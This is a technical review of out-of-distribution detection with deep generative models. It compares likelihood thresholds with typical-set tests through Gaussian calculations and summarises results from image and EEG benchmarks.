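In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) use this argument to warn against tests that flag only points with low likelihood. Their example is the centre of a Gaussian in 784 dimensions (the number of pixels in a small greyscale image), which has the highest likelihood but is highly atypical. In their view, likelihoods can show whether a point is in the support, but not where the distribution's probability is concentrated.

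Nalisnick and colleagues go further and propose that data should count as normal if it belongs to the typical set. Besides the house numbers, they point to a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. An entirely black image had the highest density of any input tested, but nobody had seen the model generate one. The black image is therefore not normal if normal images are the ones the model would produce.

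Dieleman takes the same view and gives the example of WaveNet, a neural network that generates audio one value at a time. If it always picks the most probable next value, it produces silence, even when it has text to read aloud. Even making its choices somewhat less random can muffle consonants such as "s" and "f", which are a kind of noise. Picking the most probable value at each step doesn't necessarily produce the most probable recording, but the example shows how removing ordinary randomness can make a sample less like real speech.

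As with the average man, rarity alone does not make an input abnormal, since any particular sequence with 75 heads is far rarer than 100 heads. A better reason to call an input abnormal is that something else is more likely to have produced it. Suppose there was a one in a billion chance that someone had swapped the biased coin for a two-headed one. After 100 heads, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 that they did. A machine built to print one particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails would explain that sequence just as well, but there are 2.4 × 10^23 such sequences, and nobody has a reason to suspect a machine for the one that came up.

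The case for rejecting very probable inputs, like the case for high-density regions, depends on an assumption about anomalies. It is strong if foreign sources tend to produce simple, repetitive inputs to which the model gives a high likelihood, as a stuck sensor or a camera with its lens cap on might. If anomalies were instead spread evenly over all sequences, 100 heads would be excellent evidence of normality, because the biased coin produces that sequence about 4 × 10^17 times as often as a uniform source does.

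Choi and colleagues ended up preferring another score. They trained five models of the same kind from different random starting points and scored an image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of that log-likelihood across the models. An image therefore scores lower if the models disagree about it. The score is based on the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC) and is meant to guard against errors in the likelihoods. It has no term for typicality, and when Choi and colleagues tried it on Gaussians fitted to simulated data, it was highest at the centre, just like the likelihood.

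They therefore expected the score to miss the house numbers, but it detected them, and did much better than a baseline that measured how far an image's noise vector was from the shell of radius √3072, about 55.4. But Glow had not put its training images on that shell. The average distances from the origin for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, ranged from 42 to 54. The baseline tested for the shell of an ideal Gaussian, so we can conclude little from its failure about a test that compares an image's likelihood with those of real training images. Nalisnick and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce the performance of the WAIC score.

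## Where the two definitions agree and where they differ

For a standard Gaussian, a high-density region is a ball centred on the mode, and a typical set is usually a shell with about the same outer radius. The two definitions therefore differ mainly in whether they include the centre of the ball. In 100 dimensions, 95 per cent of samples lie within a radius of about 11.15 and 5 per cent within about 8.83, based on the chi-squared distribution of the squared distance. Volume grows as the hundredth power of the radius, so the smaller ball takes up only (8.83/11.15)^100, or about 7 × 10^−11, of the larger ball's volume.

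It also removes 5 per cent of the samples, so the shell must extend further out to replace them. A shell that leaves out 2.5 per cent of samples at each end runs from 8.62 to 11.38. It holds 95 per cent of samples, like the ball, but has 7.8 times the volume because its outer surface is 0.23 further out. This difference is small for 100 dimensions. It is equivalent to stretching every axis by 2 per cent, or to 0.03 bits per dimension.

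The ball and the shell classify 95 per cent of samples the same way. Both accept 92.5 per cent and reject the outermost 2.5 per cent. Only the ball accepts the innermost 2.5 per cent, and only the shell accepts the 2.5 per cent at radii between 11.15 and 11.38.

With fewer dimensions, the typical set may contain the mode. In ten dimensions, the surprise at the mode is only 5 nats (units of natural logarithm) below the entropy, so a typical set wide enough to hold more than 97.1 per cent of samples also contains the mode. In 100 dimensions, a typical set that contained the mode would have to hold all but about one in 85 million samples. The two definitions can therefore conflict over the mode only when the dimension is high enough, or the typical set narrow enough, to exclude it.

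### Swapping sequences

Since the two sets are so similar, a preference for the typical set needs a reason. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that the usual reason fails. They use the coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Replacing one sequence with 75 per cent heads in its typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size but higher total probability, because the all-heads sequence is more probable than the one it replaces.

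Anyone who prefers the typical set because it is small and contains nearly all the probability should therefore prefer the new set, even though it excludes a sequence with exactly the expected number of heads. Zhang and colleagues conclude that excluding the all-heads sequence is just as arbitrary as excluding that one. They do not recommend the new set.

For 100 tosses, this swap adds only about 3 × 10^−13 to the probability, but we can make more swaps. The typical set used in the previous section contains the sequences with 69 to 81 heads and has a probability of 87 per cent. About 3.9 × 10^19 sequences have 82 heads or more. If we add all of these and remove an equal number of sequences with 69 heads, we lose fewer than one in a million of the 69-head sequences. The set stays the same size, and its probability rises to 93 per cent.

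A defender of typical sets can reply that the members of a typical set all have a surprise per toss close to the entropy. All sequences with 75 heads have the same surprise, so a rule based on surprise cannot drop one of them and keep the others. To drop just one, a rule would have to refer to the order of the tosses.

This is a good reply to the swapped set, but it does not justify leaving out the all-heads sequence. No other sequence has the same surprise, so a rule can include it without treating equally surprising sequences differently. "At least 69 heads" describes a shared property as well as "69 to 81 heads" does, and it sets a minimum probability. Using it instead makes the set larger by about 3 parts in 10 million and raises the set's total probability to 93 per cent. However, the most probable member is then 6 × 10^14 times as probable as the least probable, compared with 530,000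 times in the typical set.

Zhang and colleagues regard near-equal probability as the only property that distinguishes the typical set from other small sets with high probability, and they see no reason why detection needs it. The reason would have to come from a fact about anomalies, since size and total probability favour using only a lower threshold on density.

### Spread-out and packed anomalies

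At a given false alarm rate, a detector that rejects only inputs below a density threshold has all its false alarms on inputs with unusually low density. A typicality test is in effect two-sided, so some of its false alarms are on inputs with unusually high density. The minimum volume theorem implies that the one-sided detector works better when anomalies are spread evenly over a large region. But that detector misses all anomalies packed into the small, dense region around the mode.

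Suppose each test rejects 5 per cent of normal data from the Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The test with only a lower density threshold then rejects inputs further than 11.15 from the mode, and the two-sided test rejects those further than 11.38 or nearer than 8.62. (These two-sided limits exclude equal shares of normal data at each end. Centring the shell on the entropy instead would put its edges at 8.51 and 11.30.) The table gives the share of inputs that each test rejects.

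| Source of inputs | Lower threshold | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data (false alarms) | 5% | 5% |
| Spread evenly through a ball of radius 11.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 1.1 | 40% | 30% |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 0.9 | 0.05% | 29% |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 0.8 | 0.000005% | 87% |

When anomalies are spread evenly, the two-sided test misses 7.8 times as many as the lower threshold, because the region it accepts has 7.8 times the volume. This difference matters only for anomalies close to the data. If the anomalies filled a ball of radius 20, either test would miss fewer than one in 10^24 of them. When anomalies are packed near the mode, the lower threshold catches fewer of them than rejecting 5 per cent of inputs at random would.

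The two-sided test is not the best choice against either kind of anomaly. Someone who expected only packed anomalies would do better to reject just the innermost 5 per cent of normal samples, which would catch 93 per cent of the packed anomalies with standard deviation 0.8. The two-sided test is useful to someone who does not know which kind to expect, and it need not split its false alarms equally between the two sides. If it rejects the outermost 4 per cent of normal samples and the innermost 1 per cent, it catches 91 per cent of the evenly spread anomalies and 76 per cent of the packed ones. At least for this Gaussian, guarding against packed anomalies only slightly reduces the detection of evenly spread ones.

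The difference between the two kinds of anomaly is largely one of entropy. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from a decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022). Let P be the source of normal data, Q the source of anomalies and p_θ the model. The average log-likelihood of normal data minus that of anomalies is

[H(Q) − H(P)] + [KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ)].

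H is the entropy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits a source and is zero for a perfect fit. A lower threshold works well when this sum is large and positive. If the model fits the normal data perfectly, the last term is zero, and the model's poor fit to the anomalies always helps. The entropy term helps only if the anomalies are more spread out than the normal data.

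For the anomalies with standard deviation 0.8, the entropy term is −22.3 nats and the poor-fit term is only 4.3, so on average they score 18 nats higher than normal data. With standard deviation 1.1, the two terms are 9.5 and 1.0, and the anomalies score 10.5 nats lower on average. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* gives a theoretical argument that raising the entropy of the anomalies can improve detection by likelihood, and reports supporting experiments on ten pairs of datasets.

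No test does well against every kind of anomaly. Zhang and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that any score based on an input's density fails to distinguish some foreign sources from normal data. One of their examples moves each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The samples now form a line instead of a round cloud, but their densities under the original Gaussian have the same distribution as before, so neither a lower threshold nor a two-sided test can detect the change.

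An intelligent opponent would look for such blind spots. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, treat detection as a game in which a learner chooses a rejection rule with a false-alarm rate of at most δ, and an adversary chooses the distribution of attacks. They note that most earlier work assumed that rejecting low-density points was a good solution.

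If the adversary knows a fixed rule and can send any input, it will send one that the rule accepts. This could be the mode if the rule is a lower threshold, or any point in the shell if it is a two-sided test. The learner could instead reject every input with probability δ, which would catch a share δ of attacks. No rule that rejects a share δ of normal data can guarantee more, because it must reject some input with probability δ or less, and the adversary can send that one. To do better, the learner needs some limit on what the adversary can do. El-Yaniv and Nisenson analyse several such limits and show that a rule with some randomness can have a significant advantage over a fixed one.

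### Origin, resemblance and safety

People who disagree about whether the mode counts as normal are sometimes answering different questions. They may want to know whether an input came from the same source as the training data, whether it resembles that data, or whether it is safe to treat as normal.

The density of normal data is not enough to determine whether an input is an anomaly, because the best test also uses the density of anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and anomalies follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of only 0.86, because −2 and 2 get the same score. A model centred far to the left of 0 fits the normal data badly, but it raises the AUROC to 0.92,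 the highest possible here, because its score falls as x rises.

Judging whether an input resembles normal data doesn't require specifying another source it might have come from, but the judgment depends on which features of the input matter, such as distance or graininess for the grey picture. Li and colleagues think typicality is closer than density to what people want from a detector. They also note that different notions of typicality can behave very differently and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

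An input can also resemble the training data without coming from the same source, as when a broken camera keeps sending one genuine photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their typicality test can fail, even with large batches of inputs, when the other source's typical set lies inside the model's. Conversely, the two-sided test excludes a central region that contains one in 40 genuine Gaussian samples.

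Whether an input is safe depends on how it is used next. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) consider monitors meant to stop a neural network's mistakes from causing harm. They define the network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and argue that a monitor should reject inputs outside this scope, whether or not they come from the training distribution.

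Guérin and colleagues use a CIFAR-10 classifier to show how detecting foreign inputs differs from catching errors. The classifier labels 93.7 per cent of the original test images correctly, but only about 80.4 per cent when they are brightened by a factor of 2 and about 37.9 per cent at a factor of 4. At a factor of 2, a perfect detector of brightened images would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. It would also let through all the mistakes on the original images. Guérin and colleagues also tested six monitors on 27 foreign datasets with two network designs. They concluded that good results at detecting foreign inputs can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors.

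The all-black image had the highest density under a model of clothing pictures, but whether it is a safe input depends on the use. A clothing classifier has no correct label for it, so it is unsafe there however normality is defined. A lossless compressor for the same pictures can store it perfectly, probably in very few bits. Neither a high-density region nor a typical set accounts for this difference in use.

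### What the choice depends on

Calculations with Gaussians show what each test would catch, but not which anomalies occur in practice or whether real models behave like Gaussians. The choice between the definitions depends on four disputed points.

1. Do detectors gain by rejecting high likelihoods? If they do on real foreign data, packed anomalies are common enough to justify the cost of a two-sided test. *SCOPED* (2025) goes as far as to define out-of-distribution points as those outside the typical set. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes both kinds of score, computed from the same type of generative model, in a benchmark on recordings of brain activity.

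2. Is the model at fault? Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods of foreign images to errors in the model. Others, according to a review of earlier work in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), blame low-level features that different datasets share, or the tendency of simple images to get high likelihoods. If the model is at fault, a two-sided test may still be a useful repair, but its success would not show that typical sets are the right definition of normal data.

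3. Do the log-likelihoods of real data concentrate? *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns that it is difficult to extend the idea of a typical set beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components, and keep the concentration found in a Gaussian. If the log-likelihoods of normal data vary widely, an upper threshold must either reject many normal inputs or sit too high to catch much.

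4. Will anything search the inner region? Anomalies scattered evenly through the 95 per cent ball would land in its innermost part about 7 times in 10^11. A program that adjusts an input to raise its density does not depend on that kind of luck, because in a Gaussian every step uphill leads towards the mode.

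## Typicality tests on deep generative models

The dispute over typical sets in machine learning began with a failure of the high-density rule on images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Nalisnick and others, reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs give higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs themselves. The paper tested a variational autoencoder, Glow, and the autoregressive model PixelCNN. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Morningstar, Ham and colleagues credit Hendrycks and colleagues with exposing similar failures.

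When Morningstar and colleagues trained Glow on photographs and used house numbers as foreign data, a plain likelihood threshold had an AUROC of 0.064. This means that a random house number had a lower likelihood than a random photograph only about 6 per cent of the time. The same threshold worked well when they swapped the two datasets, with an AUROC of 0.990.

More training would not necessarily help. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* argues that the reversal would persist in any version of Glow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, whatever its parameters, provided its noise has a log-concave density, as Gaussian noise does. The paper suggests that the models capture low-level statistics of images rather than their content, but does not settle whether the problem lies in the models or in high-dimensional likelihoods generally.

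### The 2019 test

A year later, Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition of a typical set into a test that evaluates a batch of M inputs together, where M can be 1.

1. Set aside some normal images for validation and train a model p on the rest.
2. Estimate the entropy by averaging the surprise, −log p(x), over the training images. Call the result Ĥ.
3. Draw many batches of M images at random from the validation set. For each batch, compute the distance between its average surprise and Ĥ. The threshold is the distance that 99 per cent of these batches stay within.
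4. For a new batch x₁, …, x_M, compute the same distance,

   ε̂ = | (1/M) · [−log p(x₁) − … − log p(x_M)] − Ĥ |,

   and reject the batch if ε̂ exceeds the threshold.

The absolute value makes the test two-sided. Almost all the computation can happen before any new input arrives, and the test works with any model that gives a likelihood, even an approximate one.

The second step departs slightly from the theory. Nalisnick and colleagues first estimated the entropy from the model's own samples, but detection was markedly better when they used the training images instead. The two estimates would agree for a perfect model. With an imperfect model, using the training images means comparing the likelihoods of new inputs with those of real data, whether or not that data falls in the model's typical set.

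The next table shows how often the test rejected foreign batches with Glow as the model. The false alarm rate on normal test data was between 0 and 2 per cent. ImageNet is a large and varied collection of photographs.

| Training data | Foreign data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
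| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

These were good results in 2019 for a problem on which the usual threshold did worse than guessing. But an ordinary t-test for a difference in average log-likelihood gave similar results, detecting 44 per cent of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10. The important step was to test for a difference in either direction.

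The outcome also depended heavily on the model. Nalisnick and colleagues trained three models on Fashion-MNIST, the pictures of clothing, and tested them on NotMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. With the variational autoencoder, the test rejected 99 per cent of NotMNIST batches at M = 2. With PixelCNN, it rejected only 1 per cent at both M = 2 and M = 25, because the likelihoods of letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly. The images still differed detectably, since another method that compared the images themselves, with some help from PixelCNN, rejected every NotMNIST batch of ten.

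Two other failures involved photographs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20 per cent of batches from CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred categories instead of ten, even at M = 150. This is perhaps understandable, since the two collections look much alike. The failure with Glow trained on the faces in CelebA was more serious. The average surprise of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces was, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images without also rejecting the faces, and larger batches would not have helped.

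### Single inputs

A batch test needs inputs that arrive in groups, with each group either all normal or all foreign. A medical classifier usually gets one scan at a time, and a single foreign scan in a batch of 25 normal ones would barely move the average.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive because averaging reduces the spread. If the log-likelihoods of normal images have standard deviation σ, the average over M of them has standard deviation σ/√M. Suppose the log-likelihoods of foreign images have the same spread but a mean one σ higher. With roughly Gaussian averages and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the two-sided test detects 6 per cent of single foreign images, 12 per cent of pairs, 72 per cent of batches of ten and 99 per cent of batches of 25. The measured rates for NotMNIST under Glow were similar, at 8 per cent for pairs, 69 per cent for batches of ten and 100 per cent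 for batches of 25.

Morningstar and colleagues derive a bound that shows the same problem from the side of false alarms. Let P be the source of normal data, H its entropy and q the model. Let Y be the average surprise of M normal inputs under q, minus H. The mean of Y is the divergence KL(P‖q), and its variance is Var[log q(x)]/M. By Markov's inequality applied to Y²,

P(|Y| > ε) ≤ (KL(P‖q)² + Var[log q(x)]/M) / ε².

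The variance term disappears in a large batch, leaving only the model's misfit, but it remains in full for a single input. Ordinary training reduces the misfit but does not directly reduce the variance, so a well-fitted model can still assign widely varying likelihoods to normal inputs.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* cites concentration results only for the stationary ergodic sources already discussed and for log-concave distributions. Many distributions met in practice belong to neither class.

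Later researchers nevertheless mostly used the test on single inputs, scoring each by |−log p(x) − Ĥ|. Morningstar and colleagues found that for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 0.870 against SVHN but only 0.548 against CIFAR-100. For Glow trained on CelebA, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.634.

### Splitting the likelihood into parts

Several later methods keep the idea of typicality but apply it to something other than the total likelihood. For a normalizing flow, the log-likelihood of an image is a sum of two terms:

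log p(x) = log p(z) + log |J(x)|.

Here z is the image's noise vector, and the second term is the correction for volume.

The annulus check, which Choi and colleagues tried with little success, uses only z and its distance from the shell of radius √d. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a version that sets the shell's width with validation data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected 35 per cent of SVHN batches at M = 25, while the likelihood-based test detected all of them. On ImageNet pairs, the annulus check detected 87 per cent and the likelihood-based test 64 per cent. With Glow trained on images of clothing, the annulus check detected 96 per cent of NotMNIST pairs but no batches of MNIST's handwritten digits, at any size. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the likelihood-based test benefits from the volume term, which the annulus check leaves out.

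Morningstar and colleagues named density of states estimation after a term from physics, where the density of states is the number of configurations of a system that share a given value of some quantity, such as energy. Their method computes a few statistics for every training image and fits a smooth distribution to each statistic's values. A new image gets a high score if its values are common among the training images. If the likelihood were the only statistic, this would be a kind of typicality test, since a very high likelihood is as rare among training images as a very low one.

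For Glow, Morningstar and colleagues used three statistics: the total log-likelihood and the two terms that sum to it. The separate terms help because different pairs can have the same sum. When Glow was trained on faces, the faces and the CIFAR-10 photographs had similar total likelihoods, but they separated easily when one term was plotted against the other. The AUROC was 0.404 for plain likelihood and 0.634 for the two-sided test. It rose to 0.861 for the basic form of density of states estimation, which treats the statistics as independent, and to 0.949 for a form that considers them jointly.

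Nalisnick and colleagues called the overlap a fundamental limitation of deep generative models' likelihoods. They were right about the total likelihood, but the model held more information than that total. This also makes typicality less definite, because an input can be typical in its total likelihood but atypical in both of its parts, and information theory does not determine which statistics to use. Morningstar and colleagues chose their statistics by experiment and by what each kind of model made available. For a variational autoencoder, they used a different set of five.

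### Testing for leftover patterns

Another group of methods tests for structure that the model should have removed. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang and colleagues treat an image as a sequence of numbers. A model predicts each number from those before it, and the prediction errors form a new sequence. If the model has learned the training distribution correctly, the errors for an image from that distribution are uncorrelated, like white noise. An image from a different distribution should produce correlated errors, because the regularities the model learned do not fit it.

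To measure this, they rescale the errors and compute the correlation ρ̂ₗ between errors that are l places apart. The test statistic is

Q = d · (ρ̂₁² + … + ρ̂_L²),

an old tool for time series known as the Box-Pierce statistic. For independent Gaussian errors, each term d·ρ̂ₗ² averages about 1, so Q is near L. A foreign image with 3,072 values and a true correlation of only 0.1 at one lag adds about 31 to Q. For images, Wang and colleagues use only lags that correspond to vertical neighbours, since other correlations mostly add noise.

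They give an example that a typicality test misses, a sequence of length d that repeats two numbers whose squares add up to 2. The sum of squares is exactly d, so the sequence lies on the Gaussian shell, but its correlation at a lag of 2 is perfect and Q is very large. This is the continuous counterpart of the fair-coin sequence that alternates between heads and tails.

Wang and colleagues ran the white-noise test with deep autoregressive models, with autoencoders and with a simple linear model, which amounts to a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels. Their results with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the foreign data were:

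| Model | Plain threshold | Two-sided test | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Linear | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The linear model reproduces the reversal in an extreme form, so the reversal does not require a deep network. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that the earlier failures count against deep models in particular. The white-noise test did not always perform best. With a deep model trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its AUROC against SVHN was 0.62, compared with 0.93 for the two-sided test.

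*The Signal in the Noise* combines this approach with the annulus check. Its method, SITN, finds an image's noise vector by running a continuous normalizing flow backwards, from image to noise. The flow normally changes noise into an image gradually. The annulus check would measure only the vector's length, whereas SITN treats the vector's 3,072 values as a sample and compares their whole distribution with a bell curve. It also examines their frequency spectrum for signs that neighbouring values are related. The final score reflects whichever of these two tests gives the more suspicious result.

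This is close to the strong form of typicality that would reject a grey picture with one very bright pixel. In tests by its developers, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, SITN had an AUROC of 0.946 for the CIFAR-10 model against SVHN, compared with 0.790 for the two-sided test and 0.105 for plain likelihood. Against CelebA faces, its AUROC was only 0.671, though the two-sided test's was lower still, at 0.421. SITN also flags some genuine CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds, because the network leaves those backgrounds visible in the noise.

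### Gradients and curvature

Approximate mass is a score for an input x, equal to minus the length of the gradient of log p(x), so it is highest where the density is locally flat. The idea is that the area around a high-density point holds little probability if the density falls steeply on every side, whereas a flat area can hold more.

On a Gaussian, approximate mass does not favour the typical set. The gradient of a standard Gaussian's log-density has length r at distance r from the centre. It is zero at the mode, so approximate mass rates the grey picture as the most normal input, just as density does. Unlike density, it also wrongly gives a perfect score to the nearly empty midpoint of the mixture of two bell curves centred at 0 and 10, because the gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Any success the score has with a neural network must come from the particular shape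 of that network's likelihood.

*SCOPED*, first released in October 2025, adds the curvature. It relies on an identity from statistics. In one dimension, the second derivative of log p is p″/p − (p′/p)². Averaged over samples, the first term becomes the integral of p″, which is zero for well-behaved densities. The average curvature, with its sign reversed, therefore equals the average squared gradient. In many dimensions, the same holds for the total curvature κ(x), which adds up the curvatures along all the coordinates. The proposed statistic is the ratio of the two quantities at a single point:

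T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x).

For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, T(x) = r²/(dσ²), which is close to 1 on the shell and zero at the mode. Here T depends only on the density, so checking for unusual values of T is equivalent to an ordinary typicality test.

For other distributions, the identity does not determine the ratio at individual points. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses the same statistic, acknowledges that T need not equal 1 throughout the typical set of non-Gaussian data, but reports that T is consistent for normal inputs in practice. *SCOPED* accounts for this by fitting a distribution to the values of T on normal data and flagging inputs whose values are rare under it, much as density of states estimation does.

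The main advantage of *SCOPED* is speed. A diffusion model learns the gradient directly, so computing T at two noise levels takes two passes through the network and two extra derivative calculations, which each need about as much computation as a pass. The diffusion likelihood in the same comparison takes 1,000 passes. Averaged over nine pairs of image collections, the AUROC was 0.892 for *SCOPED*, 0.832 for the two-sided test with Glow and 0.928 for density of states estimation. On the original problem, with CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as foreign, *SCOPED* scored 0.814, below the two-sided test's 0.870.

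The models differ, and the results for the older methods come from an earlier paper, so small gaps mean little. A more basic problem is that the experiment used a single diffusion model, trained on CelebA faces, for every pair of datasets. When CIFAR-10 was the normal data, the formula therefore still used the density of faces. Frogs and trucks are not typical samples of that distribution, but their values of T differ from those of house numbers, so the fitted distribution of T can separate the two. The experiment shows that T is useful for comparing datasets, but it does not show that normal inputs lie in the typical set of the density being used.

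### A benchmark on brain recordings

Most of these tests use the same few image collections. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, from August 2026, compares likelihood, typicality, density of states estimation and SITN on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The comparison is cleaner than most because all four methods use the same generative model, a continuous flow trained by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion.

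Bomatter and Gouk trained the model on two-second pieces of 19-channel recordings. To create foreign data, they altered normal test recordings in five ways that could occur in a hospital, each in three versions. They changed the sampling rate, shuffled channels as if someone had plugged in the electrodes wrongly, measured voltages against a different reference, filtered out low frequencies, or filtered out high frequencies. The table gives the AUROC on a dataset from Temple University Hospital for one choice of reference and for the strongest version of each other change.

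| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| High frequencies removed (above 15 Hz) | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Low frequencies removed (below 8 Hz) | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Different reference (top of the head) | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

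Likelihood fails on the first two changes for the same reason it fails on house numbers. When a model trained on 100 measurements per second is given a recording with 200, the signal appears stretched and smooth, and smooth signals get high likelihoods. The highest likelihoods went to segments in which channels were completely flat, which in practice might mean that an electrode had come loose. A high-density rule would rate these segments as the most normal.

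Shuffling the channels or changing the reference makes a recording less predictable, which lowers its likelihood, so a plain likelihood threshold outperforms the typicality test on these recordings. Results on a second dataset, from Chung-Ang University Hospital, followed the same pattern. SITN performed best in almost every comparison, but Bomatter and Gouk both helped to develop it, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

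They also tested whether detection helps a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was 80.5 per cent on unaltered recordings and 67.5 per cent when the test set also included copies with a doubled sampling rate. With SITN rejecting suspicious inputs, the classifier labelled about half of the combined set and was correct on 80.7 per cent of those.

### Gains and losses against a plain threshold

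*LACToS* (2026), which applies typicality to small regions of an image, states that typicality has worked better than likelihood for whole images, especially in high dimensions. The results above support a narrower claim, and a short calculation shows why.

Suppose the surprises of normal and foreign inputs both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, but with different means. Let X be the surprise of a random normal input and Y that of a random foreign one, both measured from the normal mean. A plain threshold has an AUROC of a = P(Y > X). The two-sided test ranks the pair correctly when Y² > X², which is to say when (Y − X)(Y + X) is positive. The factors Y − X and Y + X are independent here, and each is positive with probability a. The two-sided test therefore has an AUROC of

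a² + (1 − a)².

This is always at least one half, and it exceeds a exactly when a is less than one half. Under these assumptions, the two-sided test outperforms a plain threshold when the threshold does worse than guessing, and it underperforms any threshold that does better than guessing.

The formula is often close, even though real likelihoods don't follow bell curves of equal width. The last column below gives the formula's prediction, calculated from the plain threshold's result.

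| Model | Normal data | Foreign data | Plain threshold | Two-sided test | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.843 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| Continuous flow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.812 |
| Continuous flow | CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.706 |
| Continuous flow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.500 |

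The first three rows are from Morningstar and colleagues, and the others are from *The Signal in the Noise*. In the last row, the two-sided test does worse than guessing, which should be impossible under the formula. The likelihoods of the faces cluster more tightly around the CIFAR-10 average than those of the CIFAR-10 images do, so the faces look more typical than the normal data.

The direction of the difference between the two tests is even more regular than its size. *The Signal in the Noise* includes six pairs of collections and 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, noise and fog. Adding the 30 comparisons on brain recordings and 24 by Wang and colleagues gives 79 cases with both scores. In 75 of them, the two-sided test beat the plain threshold if the threshold scored below 0.5 and did not if it scored above. Many of the cases share data and models, so they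 are not independent, but they show little sign that either test is better in general.

Whether the two-sided test beats a plain threshold depends on whether the foreign inputs are simpler or messier than the normal ones. Gaussian blur makes a photograph more predictable, and the two-sided test raises the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68. Frost makes it less predictable, and the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.71. Both methods detect added noise almost perfectly.

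The two-sided test isn't the best use of the likelihood, even where it gains most. For Glow and SVHN, reversing the plain threshold so that high likelihoods count as suspicious would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.064 = 0.936, compared with 0.870 for the two-sided test. The two-sided test also rejects genuine inputs that have high likelihoods. SITN examined the images that the test rated most foreign in a mix of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

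### Choosing the foreign data

Neither rule has a general advantage, so benchmark results depend on the choice of foreign data. Noisy images would favour the high-density rule, while blurred images would favour the typical set. Results also depend on the method of averaging. Over all the pairs that Morningstar and colleagues tested, plain likelihood had a better average rank than the two-sided test, 2.2 compared with 2.7, because it did slightly better on many easy pairs and much worse on a few hard ones. They still judged the two-sided test more reliable, which is sensible if one disastrous failure is worse than several small ones.

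Better results from the two-sided test do not show whether the model is at fault. A better model is not reliably a better detector, either. Li and colleagues report that detection does not improve steadily as a model assigns higher likelihood to held-out normal data. Plain likelihood even performed worse on the brain recordings with a doubled sampling rate as Bomatter and Gouk added training data.

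In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels, to find out whether likelihood detects out-of-distribution data poorly only when the model is trained on pixels. A typicality test could also behave quite differently on such features than on the original images.

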